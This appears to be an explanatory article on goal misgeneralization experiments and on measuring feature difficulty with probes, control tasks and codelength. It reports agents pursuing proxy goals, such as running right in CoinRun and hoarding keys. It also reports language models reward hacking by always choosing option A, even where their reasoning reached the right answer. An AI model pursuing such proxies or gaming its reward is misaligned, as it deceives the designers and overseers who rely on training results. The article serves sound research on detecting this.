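# Matching the difficulty of intended and proxy goals in misgeneralization experiments

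## Two goals that fit the same training data

Goal misgeneralization occurs when an AI system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal its designers did not intend. It can happen even when the designers reward exactly the right thing. A system trained on examples or rewards learns a rule that fits them, and usually more than one rule fits. If two of those rules amount to different goals, the system can do perfectly well in training while pursuing the wrong one, and nobody will notice until it meets a situation where the two goals lead to different actions.

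Researchers have built many small experiments of this kind to see which goal a system picks up. When a system picks up the unintended goal, the result is hard to interpret. The system may have a built-in tendency towards goals of that sort, or the intended goal may have been harder to see, compute or learn in that experiment.

### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by Langosco, Koch and colleagues, provides the standard example. They used reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries out actions and a training algorithm strengthens whatever leads to reward, to train an agent to play CoinRun, an arcade-style game with automatically generated levels. The agent starts on the left, must get past enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. In training, the coin always lay at the far right of the level, next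 to a wall. When the researchers then moved the coin to random places, the agent still handled the enemies and obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level.

Here the intended goal, the one the designers wanted the agent to pursue, was reaching the coin. Going right was a proxy goal, an unintended goal that is correlated with the intended one in training but not later. Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization as the case where an agent earns little reward in a changed environment because it still acts capably but appears to optimise a different reward.

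Goal misgeneralization differs from a capability failure, in which an agent stops doing anything sensible. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) produced both failures in a single agent, which had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. When they flipped its view upside down, it got stuck. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, it followed that bot skilfully and collected repeated penalties. They define a goal as a task that the agent's behaviour can be viewed as solving, so the agent need not represent a goal internally or want anything.

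Goal misgeneralization also differs from goal misspecification, in which the designers reward the wrong thing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats the two as separate ways AI can become misaligned, and uses the coin example to illustrate goal misgeneralization, which can happen even when the reward is correct.

It can be hard to tell which proxy an agent has learned. "Go to the wall" fits the CoinRun training levels as well as "go right" does. To separate them, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it passed through and kept going right. But the critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward, had learned a different proxy in the same training run, since it gave its highest values to positions just before the wall.

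The same design works on language models. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models on four-option mathematics questions whose correct answer was always option A, so solving the problem and always choosing A earned the same reward. On test questions with the answers shuffled, a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, chose A 99% of the time and got about 26% right, close to chance. A copy trained on shuffled answers got about 67% right. Larger Qwen2.5 models mostly did not learn the shortcut, but size alone does not explain this, because the accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 fell from 82% to 31%.

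### What makes training data ambiguous

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formally define this situation in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. Let S be the set of conditions that an agent meets in its training environment, U the objective that the designers reward, and Ũ an alternative objective. The environment is ambiguous between U and Ũ if, under every condition in S, the two objectives have the same set of optimal policies, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions from observations.

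They derive an impossibility result from this. Suppose a training procedure may return any agent that performs optimally in training, and the training environment is ambiguous between U and another objective that diverges badly from U in other environments. Then the procedure may return an agent that pursues the other objective in those environments. More training under the same conditions does not help, because that agent already performs optimally under them.

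Real training data are rarely ambiguous in such a strict sense. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) use a looser, one-sided condition. They call a level non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the intended goal. In their example, a mouse searches mazes for cheese. When the cheese is in the corner, a mouse that heads for the corner loses no reward, so only levels with the cheese somewhere else provide a training signal against corner-seeking.

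Suppose those levels make up a share α of training, and the total reward in each level lies between 0 and 1. A corner-seeking mouse then loses at most α in average reward. If training can stop anywhere within ε of the best possible score, and α is no larger than ε, then training can stop with a corner-seeking mouse.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues state that they characterise the possibility of goal misgeneralization and do not model which policy a learner will find. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels made the agent go for the coin far more reliably, even though an agent that always ran right would have lost very little reward on those levels.

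So something other than the reward must determine which of the fitting rules the network learns. Shah and colleagues attribute this to random effects, such as the network's random starting values, and to inductive bias, a learner's tendency to learn some rules rather than others that fit the training data equally well. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) give a toy example in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. Shape would have solved the task, and so would counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The network learned to use location instead. It was fully connected, meaning that every pixel had its own separate connections. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters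 all over the image, could not have used location, by design.

### Four kinds of example

Researchers who study language and images usually talk about features rather than goals, the term used in work on agents. The target feature t is the one the designer wants the model to use, and the spurious feature s corresponds to the proxy. In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) sort all possible examples into four cells by whether each feature is present.

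In a hypothetical experiment, a simulated delivery robot walks down a corridor, and at each door it either enters or walks on. Its designers reward it for entering rooms with a delivery mark on the door plate. By an oversight, every marked door in training is green and every unmarked door is white.

| Door | Features present | In training? | Robot that follows the mark | Robot that follows the paint |
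|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green, marked | both | yes | enters | enters |
| White, unmarked | neither | yes | walks on | walks on |
| Green, unmarked | proxy only | no | walks on | enters |
| White, marked | target only | no | enters | walks on |

Training settles the correct action in the "both" and "neither" cells and leaves the other two open. Four simple rules therefore get a perfect training score: follow the mark, follow the paint, enter only if both are present, or enter if either is. A disagreement test with proxy-only and target-only doors separates them. The test needs both kinds of door because a robot that enters only when it finds mark and paint together will correctly walk past every green, unmarked door, and a researcher who tested only those doors would conclude that it had learned to follow the mark.

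The designers could also put some green, unmarked doors into training. Raising the share of such examples, called the proxy-only rate, adds evidence against the proxy and lowers its predictivity, which is how reliably a feature indicates the correct label in the training data. With a proxy-only rate of 5%, the paint indicates the correct choice 95% of the time, while the mark always does. But these examples don't rule out the rule "enter only if both are present". Something like that may have happened in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, where Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) raised the proxy-only rate while training the language model GPT-2. Reward rose on proxy-only prompts, but results on target-only prompts were mixed. The researchers suggest that the model may have learned to treat each kind of training prompt separately.

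When two features are equally predictive, predictivity cannot explain why a model uses one rather than the other. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) built artificial data in which each of two features indicated the label 90% of the time, and their networks relied on the one that was easier to extract from the input. They call this property availability. Lovering and colleagues call it extractability, meaning how easily a given learner can learn to detect a feature from its input or its existing internal representation.

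### One score, several explanations

Suppose the robot has trained only on green, marked doors and white, unmarked ones. In the disagreement test it enters 90 out of 100 green, unmarked doors and walks past 90 out of 100 white, marked ones. It clearly follows the paint, but at least four situations could have led to that score.

*It cannot perceive the mark.* The mark is a small dot, which vanishes when the simulator shrinks the camera image before passing it to the network. The designers can check this with a single-feature control, painting every door white so that a new robot has only the plates to learn from. That robot never does better than chance. This happens in practice. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, re-examined a maze in which agents had learned to seek a yellow line, and found that shrinking the image hid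 line-shaped objects about half the time and gem-shaped ones only about a fifth of the time. Experimenters can also be wrong about what a learner perceives. Geirhos and colleagues recount that rats once seemed to navigate a maze by subtle differences in wall colour, which their eyes can barely register, but were actually smelling the paint.

*The mark takes more computation.* The plate is now large and sharp, but it carries three digits, and the room is a delivery room if they add up to an even number. The robot can recognise green at a glance, but to use the plate it must recognise three digits and do some arithmetic. A robot trained on plates alone eventually learns the rule, though perhaps only with a bigger network or many more attempts.

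*The robot learns the mark later.* The mark is a large dot on the plate, as simple as the door's colour, but the robot can see the colour from the far end of the corridor and the dot only from one step away. An untrained robot rarely gets within a step of a door. By the time it does so regularly, it already enters green doors and collects nearly all the reward, so there is hardly any error left to learn from. The score might change completely if the designers started each attempt right in front of a door.

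*It prefers the paint when both are equally difficult.* The dot and the paint are visible from the same distance. Robots trained on either one alone learn equally fast and equally well, and a direct measure of difficulty, such as codelength (the number of bits needed to send a feature's labels using a model trained as they arrive), is the same for both. A robot trained on the two together still follows the paint. This is the only case in which the score shows a preference that difficulty does not explain.

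Definitions of goal misgeneralization treat these cases differently. Shah and colleagues require that the model be capable of the intended goal in the test setting, which they provisionally take to mean that it would need only a little extra tuning to perform that task well. A robot that cannot see the dot fails this condition, so they would call its mistake a capability failure. Langosco and colleagues' definition counts the same robot as misgeneralizing, because it acts capably but earns little reward.

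A model's written reasoning can sometimes help narrow down the explanations for its choice. In the option-A experiment, Mishra and colleagues used a second language model to judge the reasoning that came before each answer. For Qwen2.5-3B, it classified about 66% of test problems as cases where the reasoning supported the correct solution but the model chose a wrong option, usually A. A stricter check, which compared the last number in the reasoning with the correct one, put the figure at 19%. In those cases the model had read the problem and done the arithmetic, so neither perception nor an inability to compute can explain the choice. Timing still could, because training began with a stage in which the models answered with a single letter and wrote no reasoning, and "choose A" would have been much easier to learn at that point than solving the problems.

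Published results often fit more than one explanation. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained maze agents to reach an object of one colour and shape, then offered them pairs of new objects. The agents' choices tended to depend more on shape than on colour, and the researchers describe some features as more salient in learning than others. Salience in this sense summarises the agents' behaviour well, but it is compatible with any of the four explanations.

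### Why proxies might be easier to learn

Difficulty became an issue in this research because Langosco and colleagues proposed it as a cause of misgeneralization. They expected learned proxies to be easier to learn than the intended goal. A proxy may use features that are simpler or that the model's inductive biases favour more. Its reward may also be denser, meaning that the model makes progress towards the proxy more often than towards the intended goal. They compare this with evolution, which selected humans for leaving descendants, although humans care more about food and love.

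Their Keys and Chests experiment illustrates how the density of a goal may matter. An agent moved through a maze and earned reward for opening chests, each of which used up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. At test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent went out of its way to gather keys it could never use. The researchers suggest it learned to collect keys partly because that goal is less sparse than opening chests.

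Their other reason combines two possibilities. A feature can be simpler for a given network, or the network can favour it for some other reason, and an experiment that records only the final choice cannot distinguish between them. They wrote that going right in CoinRun "appears to be easier for the agent to learn". Agents with the same kind of network and image input pursued the coin far more often once it was randomly placed in 2% of the training levels, so an inability to see the coin can hardly be the main explanation. Recognising a coin may still take more computation than running right, or the agent may have learned to run right before the coin made any difference to its behaviour, or it may favour directions over objects even when both are equally easy.

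## Measuring difficulty with control tasks and codelength

To say that a robot prefers the paint to an equally difficult mark, an experimenter needs a way to measure how difficult each one is. The main methods come from research on language models, where researchers use probes to find out what a network's internal activations contain. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property of the input from those activations while the network stays frozen.

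If h is the list of numbers that a network produces for an input, a linear probe computes Wh + b and turns the result into a probability for each possible label. Training adjusts only W and b. A multilayer probe adds one or more hidden layers of its own, so it can detect more complicated patterns. The delivery robot's designers would show its network many pictures of doors, record h for each picture, and train a probe to tell marked doors from unmarked ones.

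### Why accuracy is a poor measure of difficulty

Suppose the probe gets 99% of new doors right. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, treats high accuracy as evidence that the activations contain the property, but warns that the network may never use it. Accuracy is an even weaker guide to difficulty.

One reason is that the probe may learn the task itself. In the example of the plate whose three digits must add up to an even number, the pixels fully determine the answer, so a large probe with enough examples could learn the arithmetic from the raw picture. Its score would then be no evidence of what the robot's network had computed. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, make the general point that if a representation loses no information about the input, a sufficiently expressive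 probe with enough training data can learn any task from it.

Probes do well even on networks that have learned very little. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) compared the language model ELMo with a copy whose weights above the word embeddings were all random. A probe for parts of speech reached 97.8% accuracy on the trained model and 95.7% on the randomized copy.

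Accuracy also measures only how well a probe performs after training. A probe might need training on fifty doors to learn the paint and fifty thousand to learn the mark, yet reach the same accuracy on both.

### Random labels for every word

Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. Their main example was part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe assigns each word in a sentence one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. Many words nearly always take the same tag, so a probe that can recognise the word from the activations could memorise one tag per word and score well without using any grammatical information.

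They built the control task as follows:

1. List every distinct word in the corpus. Linguists call these word types, and each occurrence of a word in a sentence is a token.
2. Draw a random tag for each word type, following the frequencies of the tags in the real data. "Cat" might become a preposition.
3. Give every occurrence of the word that same tag, whatever the sentence, in both the training and the test data.
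4. Train a new probe of the same design on the same activations with these random tags.
5. Subtract its test accuracy from the accuracy of the probe for the real tags. They call the difference selectivity.

Grammar is no help with the random tags. A probe can get them right only by recognising each word and remembering its tag, and for words that never occurred in training it can only guess. These are their results for the first layer of ELMo above the word embeddings, in per cent:

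| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers, 1,000 units each | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

Adding a large hidden layer raised accuracy on the real tags by a tenth of a point and accuracy on the random tags by more than twenty points, so the extra capacity went almost entirely into memorising. Cutting the hidden layer to ten units removed much of the network's ability to memorise and barely lowered its accuracy on the real tags. Dropout, which restrains a network by switching off random units during training, did not reliably help.

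The larger probes also made different mistakes. In company names such as "Environmental Systems Co.", they often mistakenly tagged "Systems" as a plural proper noun, while linear probes more often got it right. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the larger probes detected signs of a plural and signs of a proper noun separately and combined them. If so, the combination came from the probes, and a researcher would be wrong to attribute it to ELMo.

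Selectivity can also change how researchers compare parts of a network. A linear probe was more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which would help a probe there even if that layer doesn't represent parts of speech any better.

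### When memorising is easier than the real task

Selectivity can be negative. In a second task, probes predicted which other word in the sentence each word depends on grammatically. The control task arbitrarily assigned each word type one fixed rule: attach to itself, to the first word or to the last word. A probe with one hidden layer scored 93.0% on the control task and 92.3% on the real one.

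Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, found the same with linear probes. They followed 12 properties through the training of two Pythia language models. Selectivity was negative at every checkpoint for two of the properties: the distance between a word and the word it depends on, and the word's depth in the sentence's grammatical tree. It still rose steadily during training, so the models were becoming easier to probe for both. The researchers attribute the negative values to word identity being very easy to read from the activations, whereas these two properties depend more on context. Selectivity therefore compares the difficulty of the real task with the difficulty of memorising words, which varies from network to network.

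Hewitt and Liang had argued that only the probe itself could learn a control task, because random tags have nothing to do with language. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) objected in *Probing via Prompting* that if only the probe did the learning, it should do about equally well on the control task whatever network it reads from.

Li and colleagues tested this with an unusual probe. They trained no separate classifier. Instead they placed 200 trainable vectors in front of the input to the language model GPT-2, and let GPT-2 itself predict the tag. They compared this prompting probe with ordinary linear and multilayer probes, on both the trained GPT-2 and a copy with random weights:

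| Probe | Trained, real tags | Trained, random tags | Random weights, real tags | Random weights, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.3% | 74.5% | 13.1% | 7.7% |
| Multilayer | 94.0% | 69.6% | 47.9% | 45.7% |
| Linear | 89.6% | 48.8% | 38.8% | 35.8% |

The two standard checks of how prone a probe is to learning the task by itself gave opposite results for the prompting probe. On the trained model, it had the lowest selectivity of the three probes, at 19.8 points, which would make it the most prone. With random weights, it did barely better than always guessing the most common tag (12.6%), which would make it the least prone.

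The last column resolves the contradiction. The prompting probe's score on the random tags fell from 74.5% with the trained GPT-2 to 7.7% with an untrained one, so training must have contributed a great deal to the higher score. The multilayer probe's control score also fell, by 24 points, even though that probe doesn't use GPT-2's own layers to do its computing, as the prompting probe does. As Li and colleagues conclude, control accuracy depends on the representation as well as on the probe.

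### Controls that keep the structure a probe could exploit

A control task is informative only if its random labels follow some pattern that a probe could learn. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) used a simpler check, completely shuffling the labels of a three-way classification and retraining the probes. Average accuracy fell to chance (33.2%). This is useful evidence that the real labels mattered, but even a probe that could memorise a great deal would have scored about a third on new examples, because labels that follow no rule can't be predicted.

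Hewitt and Liang's random tags follow a rule, one tag per word, so they show whether a probe can exploit word identity. For the delivery robot, the equivalent might be door identity. If the simulator reuses the same forty doors in training and testing, a probe could learn which doors have marks by recognising their scratches and handles. The designers could check for this by giving each door a fixed random label and measuring how well a probe learns the labels.

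The check does not work if the test data contain only new doors. For this reason, *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) argues that control tasks do not suit its experiments on counting characters, in which no word appeared in both the training and the test data. Wang and colleagues computed selectivity for properties of short word sequences even though they kept the training and test sequences separate. Their control probe did worse than always guessing the average, so its score was negative, and subtracting it made selectivity higher than the real probe's own score.

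In other settings, the exploitable pattern doesn't involve words. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) had two language models reason through questions step by step. They then copied single hidden states from the reasoning into a run where the model had to answer immediately. A minority of these transplants produced the correct answer. They used a linear probe to predict which transplants would work from the hidden state alone.

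States from early in the reasoning worked more often than later ones. A probe could therefore score above chance merely by working out how far along a state came from. The researchers built two controls around this pattern:

- The origin control gives all states at the same position one fixed random label, so a probe can learn it only by recovering the position.
- The within-position control shuffles the real labels among the states at each position. Every position keeps its true success rate, but which questions succeed becomes random.

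Each probe's score is the chance that it ranks a successful state above an unsuccessful one, so guessing scores 0.5. For Llama 3.1 8B, the real probe averaged 0.836 over 25 tasks, the origin control 0.615, and the within-position control 0.552. Knowing the success rate of each position therefore helped very little, and most of what the real probe detected must have been something else. On one task, causal judgement with Qwen 2.5 7B, the real probe scored only 0.524, slightly below the origin control.

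*Refit the Probe* (2026) uses a similar design for networks that track a changing state through a sequence. The researchers moved whole sequences of labels from one input to another, which preserved how the labels change over time. The control probes did no better than guessing from position in the sequence alone, while nearly all the real probes came close to 100%.

Controls like these can show whether a probe has memorized its labels, but they cannot rank two features of the same network by difficulty. If the paint and the mark have the same label frequencies, and the designers use the same probe and the same doors for both, the control task is also the same. Subtracting its score from each feature's accuracy does not change the gap between them, so two features that both reach 99% will also tie on selectivity.

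### Counting the bits

Hewitt and Liang found that training their part-of-speech probes on fewer sentences increased selectivity, which suggests that the real task takes fewer examples to learn than a list of arbitrary tags. Codelength, a better measure of difficulty, quantifies this difference.

Voita and Titov describe codelength with two people, Alice and Bob. Both have the inputs, say a numbered stack of door pictures, but only Alice has the labels, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible. If they share a model that gives the correct label a probability p, she can send that label in −log₂ p bits. A label takes 1 bit if the model gives it a probability of 0.5, about 0.014 bits at 0.99, and about 6.6 bits at 0.01. The average number of bits per label is the log loss, which most classifiers minimise in training.

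With a well-trained model, Alice could send the labels in very few bits, but Bob does not have that model, and sending him its weights would also take bits. The online code avoids sending the weights by having both of them train the same model as the labels arrive. They agree beforehand on the type of model, the training procedure, the random seed and a division of the data into blocks. Alice sends the first block without a model, using log₂ K bits per label, where K is the number of possible labels. Both then train on that block and use the resulting model to encode and decode the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far before each new block, until all the labels have been sent.

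If the blocks end at labels t₁, t₂, …, t_S, the total is

L = t₁ log₂ K + (t₂ − t₁)ℓ₁ + (t₃ − t₂)ℓ₂ + … + (t_S − t_(S−1))ℓ_(S−1)

where ℓ₁ is the average log loss, in bits, that a model trained on the first t₁ labels incurs on the next block, ℓ₂ is the loss of a model trained on the first t₂ labels, and so on. Nobody has to send anything in practice. A researcher trains the probe several times on growing portions of the data and adds up the losses.

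Suppose the robot's designers have 1,000 labels for each feature, all of them yes or no, in blocks that end at 100, 200, 400 and 1,000. The losses below are invented:

| Labels sent | Labels already used for training | Paint: bits per label | Paint: total bits | Mark: bits per label | Mark: total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 0 | 1 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| 101–200 | 100 | 0.5 | 50 | 0.9 | 90 |
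| 201–400 | 200 | 0.2 | 40 | 0.7 | 140 |
| 401–1,000 | 400 | 0.05 | 30 | 0.3 | 180 |
| All | | | **220** | | **510** |

The uniform code, which uses one bit per label, would take 1,000 bits. Both features need fewer, but the mark needs more than twice as many as the paint. The relative codelength is the proxy's codelength divided by the intended feature's, here 220/510, or about 0.43. A value below 1 means the proxy is easier, and a value of 1 would mean the two are matched.

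The designers need to take these measurements on separate data for each feature, such as the all-white doors of the single-feature control. In the robot's original training data, the mark and the paint always go together, so their labels are identical and would give the same codelength. MSGS, a set of experiments on how language models generalise, also includes single-feature controls. Lovering and colleagues use a variant of codelength to compare their two features before fine-tuning.

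### Telling apart two features at 99%

Suppose that after training on all 1,000 labels, the probes for the paint and the mark both classify 99% of new doors correctly. Their codelengths are still 220 and 510 bits, because the last model that enters the sum was trained on only 400 labels, and the earlier ones on fewer. Codelength adds up the loss over the whole course of learning, so a feature that a probe learns slowly has a higher codelength even if the probe eventually classifies it accurately.

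Voita and Titov found a case where accuracy and codelength rank two tasks in opposite orders of difficulty. They repeated Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech experiment with a two-layer probe. On ELMo's word embeddings, the probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%). The random tags were therefore easier by accuracy, but they took 302,000 bits to send, compared with 173,000 for the real tags. The probe could memorise the random tags very well, given enough examples of each word, but it had to learn every word separately.

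Codelength also separated the trained ELMo from the scrambled copy much more clearly than accuracy did. Accuracy on parts of speech differed by only about two points, but encoding the labels took 192,000 bits with the trained model and 294,000 with the scrambled one.

Voita and Titov checked the online code against the variational code, in which Alice also sends the model's weights and they count toward the codelength. This method favors simpler models and removes unnecessary units during training. On the word embeddings it gave 163,000 bits for the real tags and 267,000 for the random ones, close to the online results. Of the 1,000 units in each of its two hidden layers, the probe for the real tags kept 33 and 49, and the probe for the random tags kept 214 and 137. In this experiment, the random tags took more examples to learn and also needed a bigger model.

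### Codes longer than guessing

A trained model can do worse than the uniform code, which requires no learning, because labels it confidently gets wrong take many bits to encode. For example, a probe on a binary task might always give its preferred answer a probability of 0.99 and be right 80% of the time. Each label it gets right takes almost no bits, but each one it gets wrong takes 6.6, so the average is 1.34 bits per label, compared with 1 bit for the uniform code.

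Small early blocks make this likely. A network with many more weights than examples can fit its first hundred labels perfectly and then make confident but baseless predictions about new examples. If it cannot learn the feature, greater confidence increases the codelength. On labels that are effectively coin tosses, a probe that is always 90% sure averages 1.74 bits per label.

*Cosine Misleads* (2026) contains a milder example from a vision-language model. One probe picked the correct answer out of four 66% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. But its log loss was 1.307 nats per answer (a nat is about 1.44 bits), which is better than the uniform code's 1.386 but worse than the 1.267 achieved by using the frequencies of the four answers.

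The example also shows why the uniform code can be too easy to beat. If 90% of doors are unmarked, a model that ignores the picture and always gives "unmarked" a probability of 0.9 needs only 0.47 bits per label on average. A codelength of 470 bits for 1,000 such doors would look like good compression, although the model had learned nothing about marks. If neither feature's code is shorter than the code from label frequencies, their ratio should not count as a match, even if it is exactly 1, because the probe may have failed equally badly on both.

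### How far a match holds

The relative codelength of two features can change with the amount of data. In the robot example, it was 0.43 after 1,000 labels. If the designers had stopped at 200, the totals would have been 150 bits for the paint and 190 for the mark, a ratio of 0.79. The ratio is closer to 1 in a small sample partly because the first block takes 100 bits for any feature.

More data can reverse the order of codelengths. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, measured codelengths for parts of speech on three layers of ELMo. With 461 labels, the word embeddings had the shortest code, at 885 nats, against 1,009 and 1,018 for the two layers above. With 474,838 labels they had the longest, at about 92,000 nats against 53,000 and 65,000. The study compared codes for one property in different layers, but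 the order of two features in one network could reverse in the same way. A feature that a probe quickly learns to detect fairly well may look easier in a small sample than one that takes longer to learn but that the probe eventually detects with almost no error.

Whitney and colleagues propose surplus description length, which counts only the loss above a target fixed in advance. With a target of 0.1 bits per label, the paint in the robot example has a surplus of 150 bits, and collecting more labels would not add to it as long as the loss stays below the target. The mark has a surplus of at least 410 bits. The designers would know this is a lower bound because the loss is still at 0.3 when the data run out. A simpler alternative is to count how many examples a probe needs to reach the target. Both measures depend on the chosen target, but the researcher has to state it.

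The choice of probe also affects the result. Voita and Titov repeated their measurements on the word embeddings with ten probes that had one or two hidden layers of 50 to 1,000 units. The random tags had the longer code with every probe, whereas accuracy was higher on the random tags with eight of the ten. The researchers reasonably describe codelength as stable on this evidence. But a claim that two features are matched depends on the size of the ratio between their codelengths as well as its direction, and the size was less stable. The real tags took 163,000 to 173,000 bits, while the random tags took 275,000 to 438,000, which was between 1.7 and 2.7 times as many, depending on the probe.

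The probe should therefore resemble the learner whose choice the experiment is about. A linear probe on a frozen network measures how easy a feature is to read from what the network already computes, and full training may change those computations. Some researchers interpret probing as a measure of inductive bias, which would make codelength an odd tool for ruling out bias as an explanation. For agents, the choice of examples also matters. If the designers measure codelength on pictures taken right in front of each door, a dot that is visible only from one step away may have exactly the same codelength as the paint, although the robot would learn the dot later.

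Finally, results vary between runs. With five random seeds and about 950,000 labels, Voita and Titov found that ranking ELMo's layers by codelength always gave the same order, while ranking them by accuracy sometimes swapped the top two. Whitney and colleagues point out that codelength can vary widely on smaller datasets, partly because it depends on the order of the examples, and they average over repeated samples to reduce this variation. With only a thousand doors, a relative codelength of 1.1 from a single run could easily come out at 0.9 if the designers shuffled the pictures and measured again.

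## Fine-tuning experiments on language models

Language models usually learn in two stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict hidden or upcoming words in a large body of text. In fine-tuning, developers train it further on a smaller dataset for a particular task. Several features of that dataset often predict the right answer equally well. Researchers can create this ambiguity deliberately, fine-tune a pretrained model on the data, and test which feature it relies on.

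These experiments differ in how far they control difficulty. In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) checked only that a model could learn each feature alone. Lovering and colleagues measured the codelength of both features, and Cruz and colleagues applied their method to reinforcement learning.

### Twenty ambiguous tasks

Warstadt and colleagues wanted to know how much pretraining a model needs before it generalises from grammar rather than from superficial properties of a sentence. They built the Mixed Signals Generalization Set (MSGS) from nine yes-or-no features:

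| Type | Question about the sentence | Example of "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Linguistic | Does it have an irregular past-tense verb? | The cats slept. |
| Linguistic | Does it have an adjective? | Lincoln was tall. |
| Linguistic | Does it use the "control" construction, where the subject of the main verb is also the subject of the second verb? | Sue is eager to sleep. |
| Linguistic | Is the main verb in the "ing" form? | Cats who eat mice are purring. |
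| Surface | Is the first word "the"? | The cat chased a mouse. |
| Surface | Is it longer than a set number of words? | The cat chased a mouse. |
| Surface | Does it contain "the"? | That cat chased the mouse. |
| Surface | Does "the" come before "a"? | The cat chased a mouse. |
| Surface | Is it in title case? | The Cat Chased a Mouse. |

Pairing each of the four linguistic features with each of the five surface features gives 20 tasks. The linguistic feature is the intended one, and the surface feature is the proxy. In the task that pairs adjectives with the word "the", every training sentence labelled 1 contains both, and every training sentence labelled 0 contains neither. Each test sentence contains exactly one of the two, so a model that relies on adjectives labels "A tall man slept" 1 and "The man slept" 0, while a model that relies on "the" gives the opposite labels.

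The researchers summarise the test results in a linguistic bias score, which is the Matthews correlation between the model's answers and the labels that the linguistic feature would give:

(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and TN are the numbers of correct "yes" and "no" answers, and FP and FN are the numbers of incorrect "yes" and "no" answers. A model that always follows the linguistic feature scores 1, and one that always follows the surface feature scores −1. The delivery robot that followed the paint at 90% of the doors in its disagreement test would score −0.8. A score of 0 is harder to interpret because different behaviors can produce it. A model that guesses at random scores about 0. A model that answers "yes" only when both features are present would answer "no" to every test sentence, which also scores 0 by convention.

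MSGS also contains a separate control for each of its nine features. If a model scored below 0.7 on the control for a feature, the researchers excluded its results on every ambiguous task that used that feature. They applied this rule separately for each learning rate, because a model might learn a feature at one rate but not at another.

Hewitt and Liang's random tags had shown that a model could pass a control by memorising, so Warstadt and colleagues generated the training and test sentences from different templates. Where a feature depended on particular words, such as irregular verbs, they also used different ones in the training and test sentences.

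Finally, they ran "inoculation" experiments, in which they replaced 0.1% (ten sentences), 0.3% or 1% of the 10,000 training sentences with sentences whose labels fit only the linguistic feature. Half of these sentences have the linguistic feature alone and half have the surface feature alone. Those with the linguistic feature alone also count against the rule "answer yes only if both are present", which is consistent with the other half.

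### Representing a feature and preferring it

The experiments used 13 versions of RoBERTa, a language model from 2019. Warstadt and colleagues pretrained 12 of them from scratch, three each on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words. The thirteenth was the public RoBERTa-base, which they estimate was pretrained on about 30 billion words. They fine-tuned each version 267 times, covering every control and every ambiguous task at each level of inoculation, with three learning rates.

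Most models passed most of the controls almost perfectly. The exceptions were adjectives and the control construction, on which models pretrained on fewer than 100 million words did poorly. But models that passed the controls did not necessarily use the linguistic features. Without inoculation, all the models trained from scratch clearly preferred surface features overall. Only RoBERTa-base leaned towards linguistic features with any consistency, and it still followed surface features much of the time.

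Models with more pretraining needed less inoculation to change their behaviour. Those pretrained on 1 billion words switched to mostly linguistic generalisations at inoculation rates between 0.1% and 0.3%, and those pretrained on 10 million or 100 million words switched between 0.3% and 1%. Those pretrained on 1 million words never completed the switch. In the task that paired irregular verbs with title case, RoBERTa-base needed ten inoculating sentences, while the models pretrained on 100 million and 1 billion words needed a hundred.

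Warstadt and colleagues conclude that models learn to represent linguistic features fairly early, but need far more pretraining to learn that those features matter. This later learning would be a change in inductive bias. Even when the presence of "the" perfectly matched the label, RoBERTa-base usually ignored it in favour of a grammatical feature.

However, the controls do not rule out the simpler explanation that one feature was easier to learn. A Matthews correlation of 0.7 corresponds to about 85% accuracy if a model makes false positives and false negatives equally often, so a model could pass with 85% on one feature and 100% on the other. Even if it gets 100% on both, one feature may have taken many more examples to learn. Probes for two features can reach the same final accuracy with very different codelengths, as the paint and the mark illustrate.

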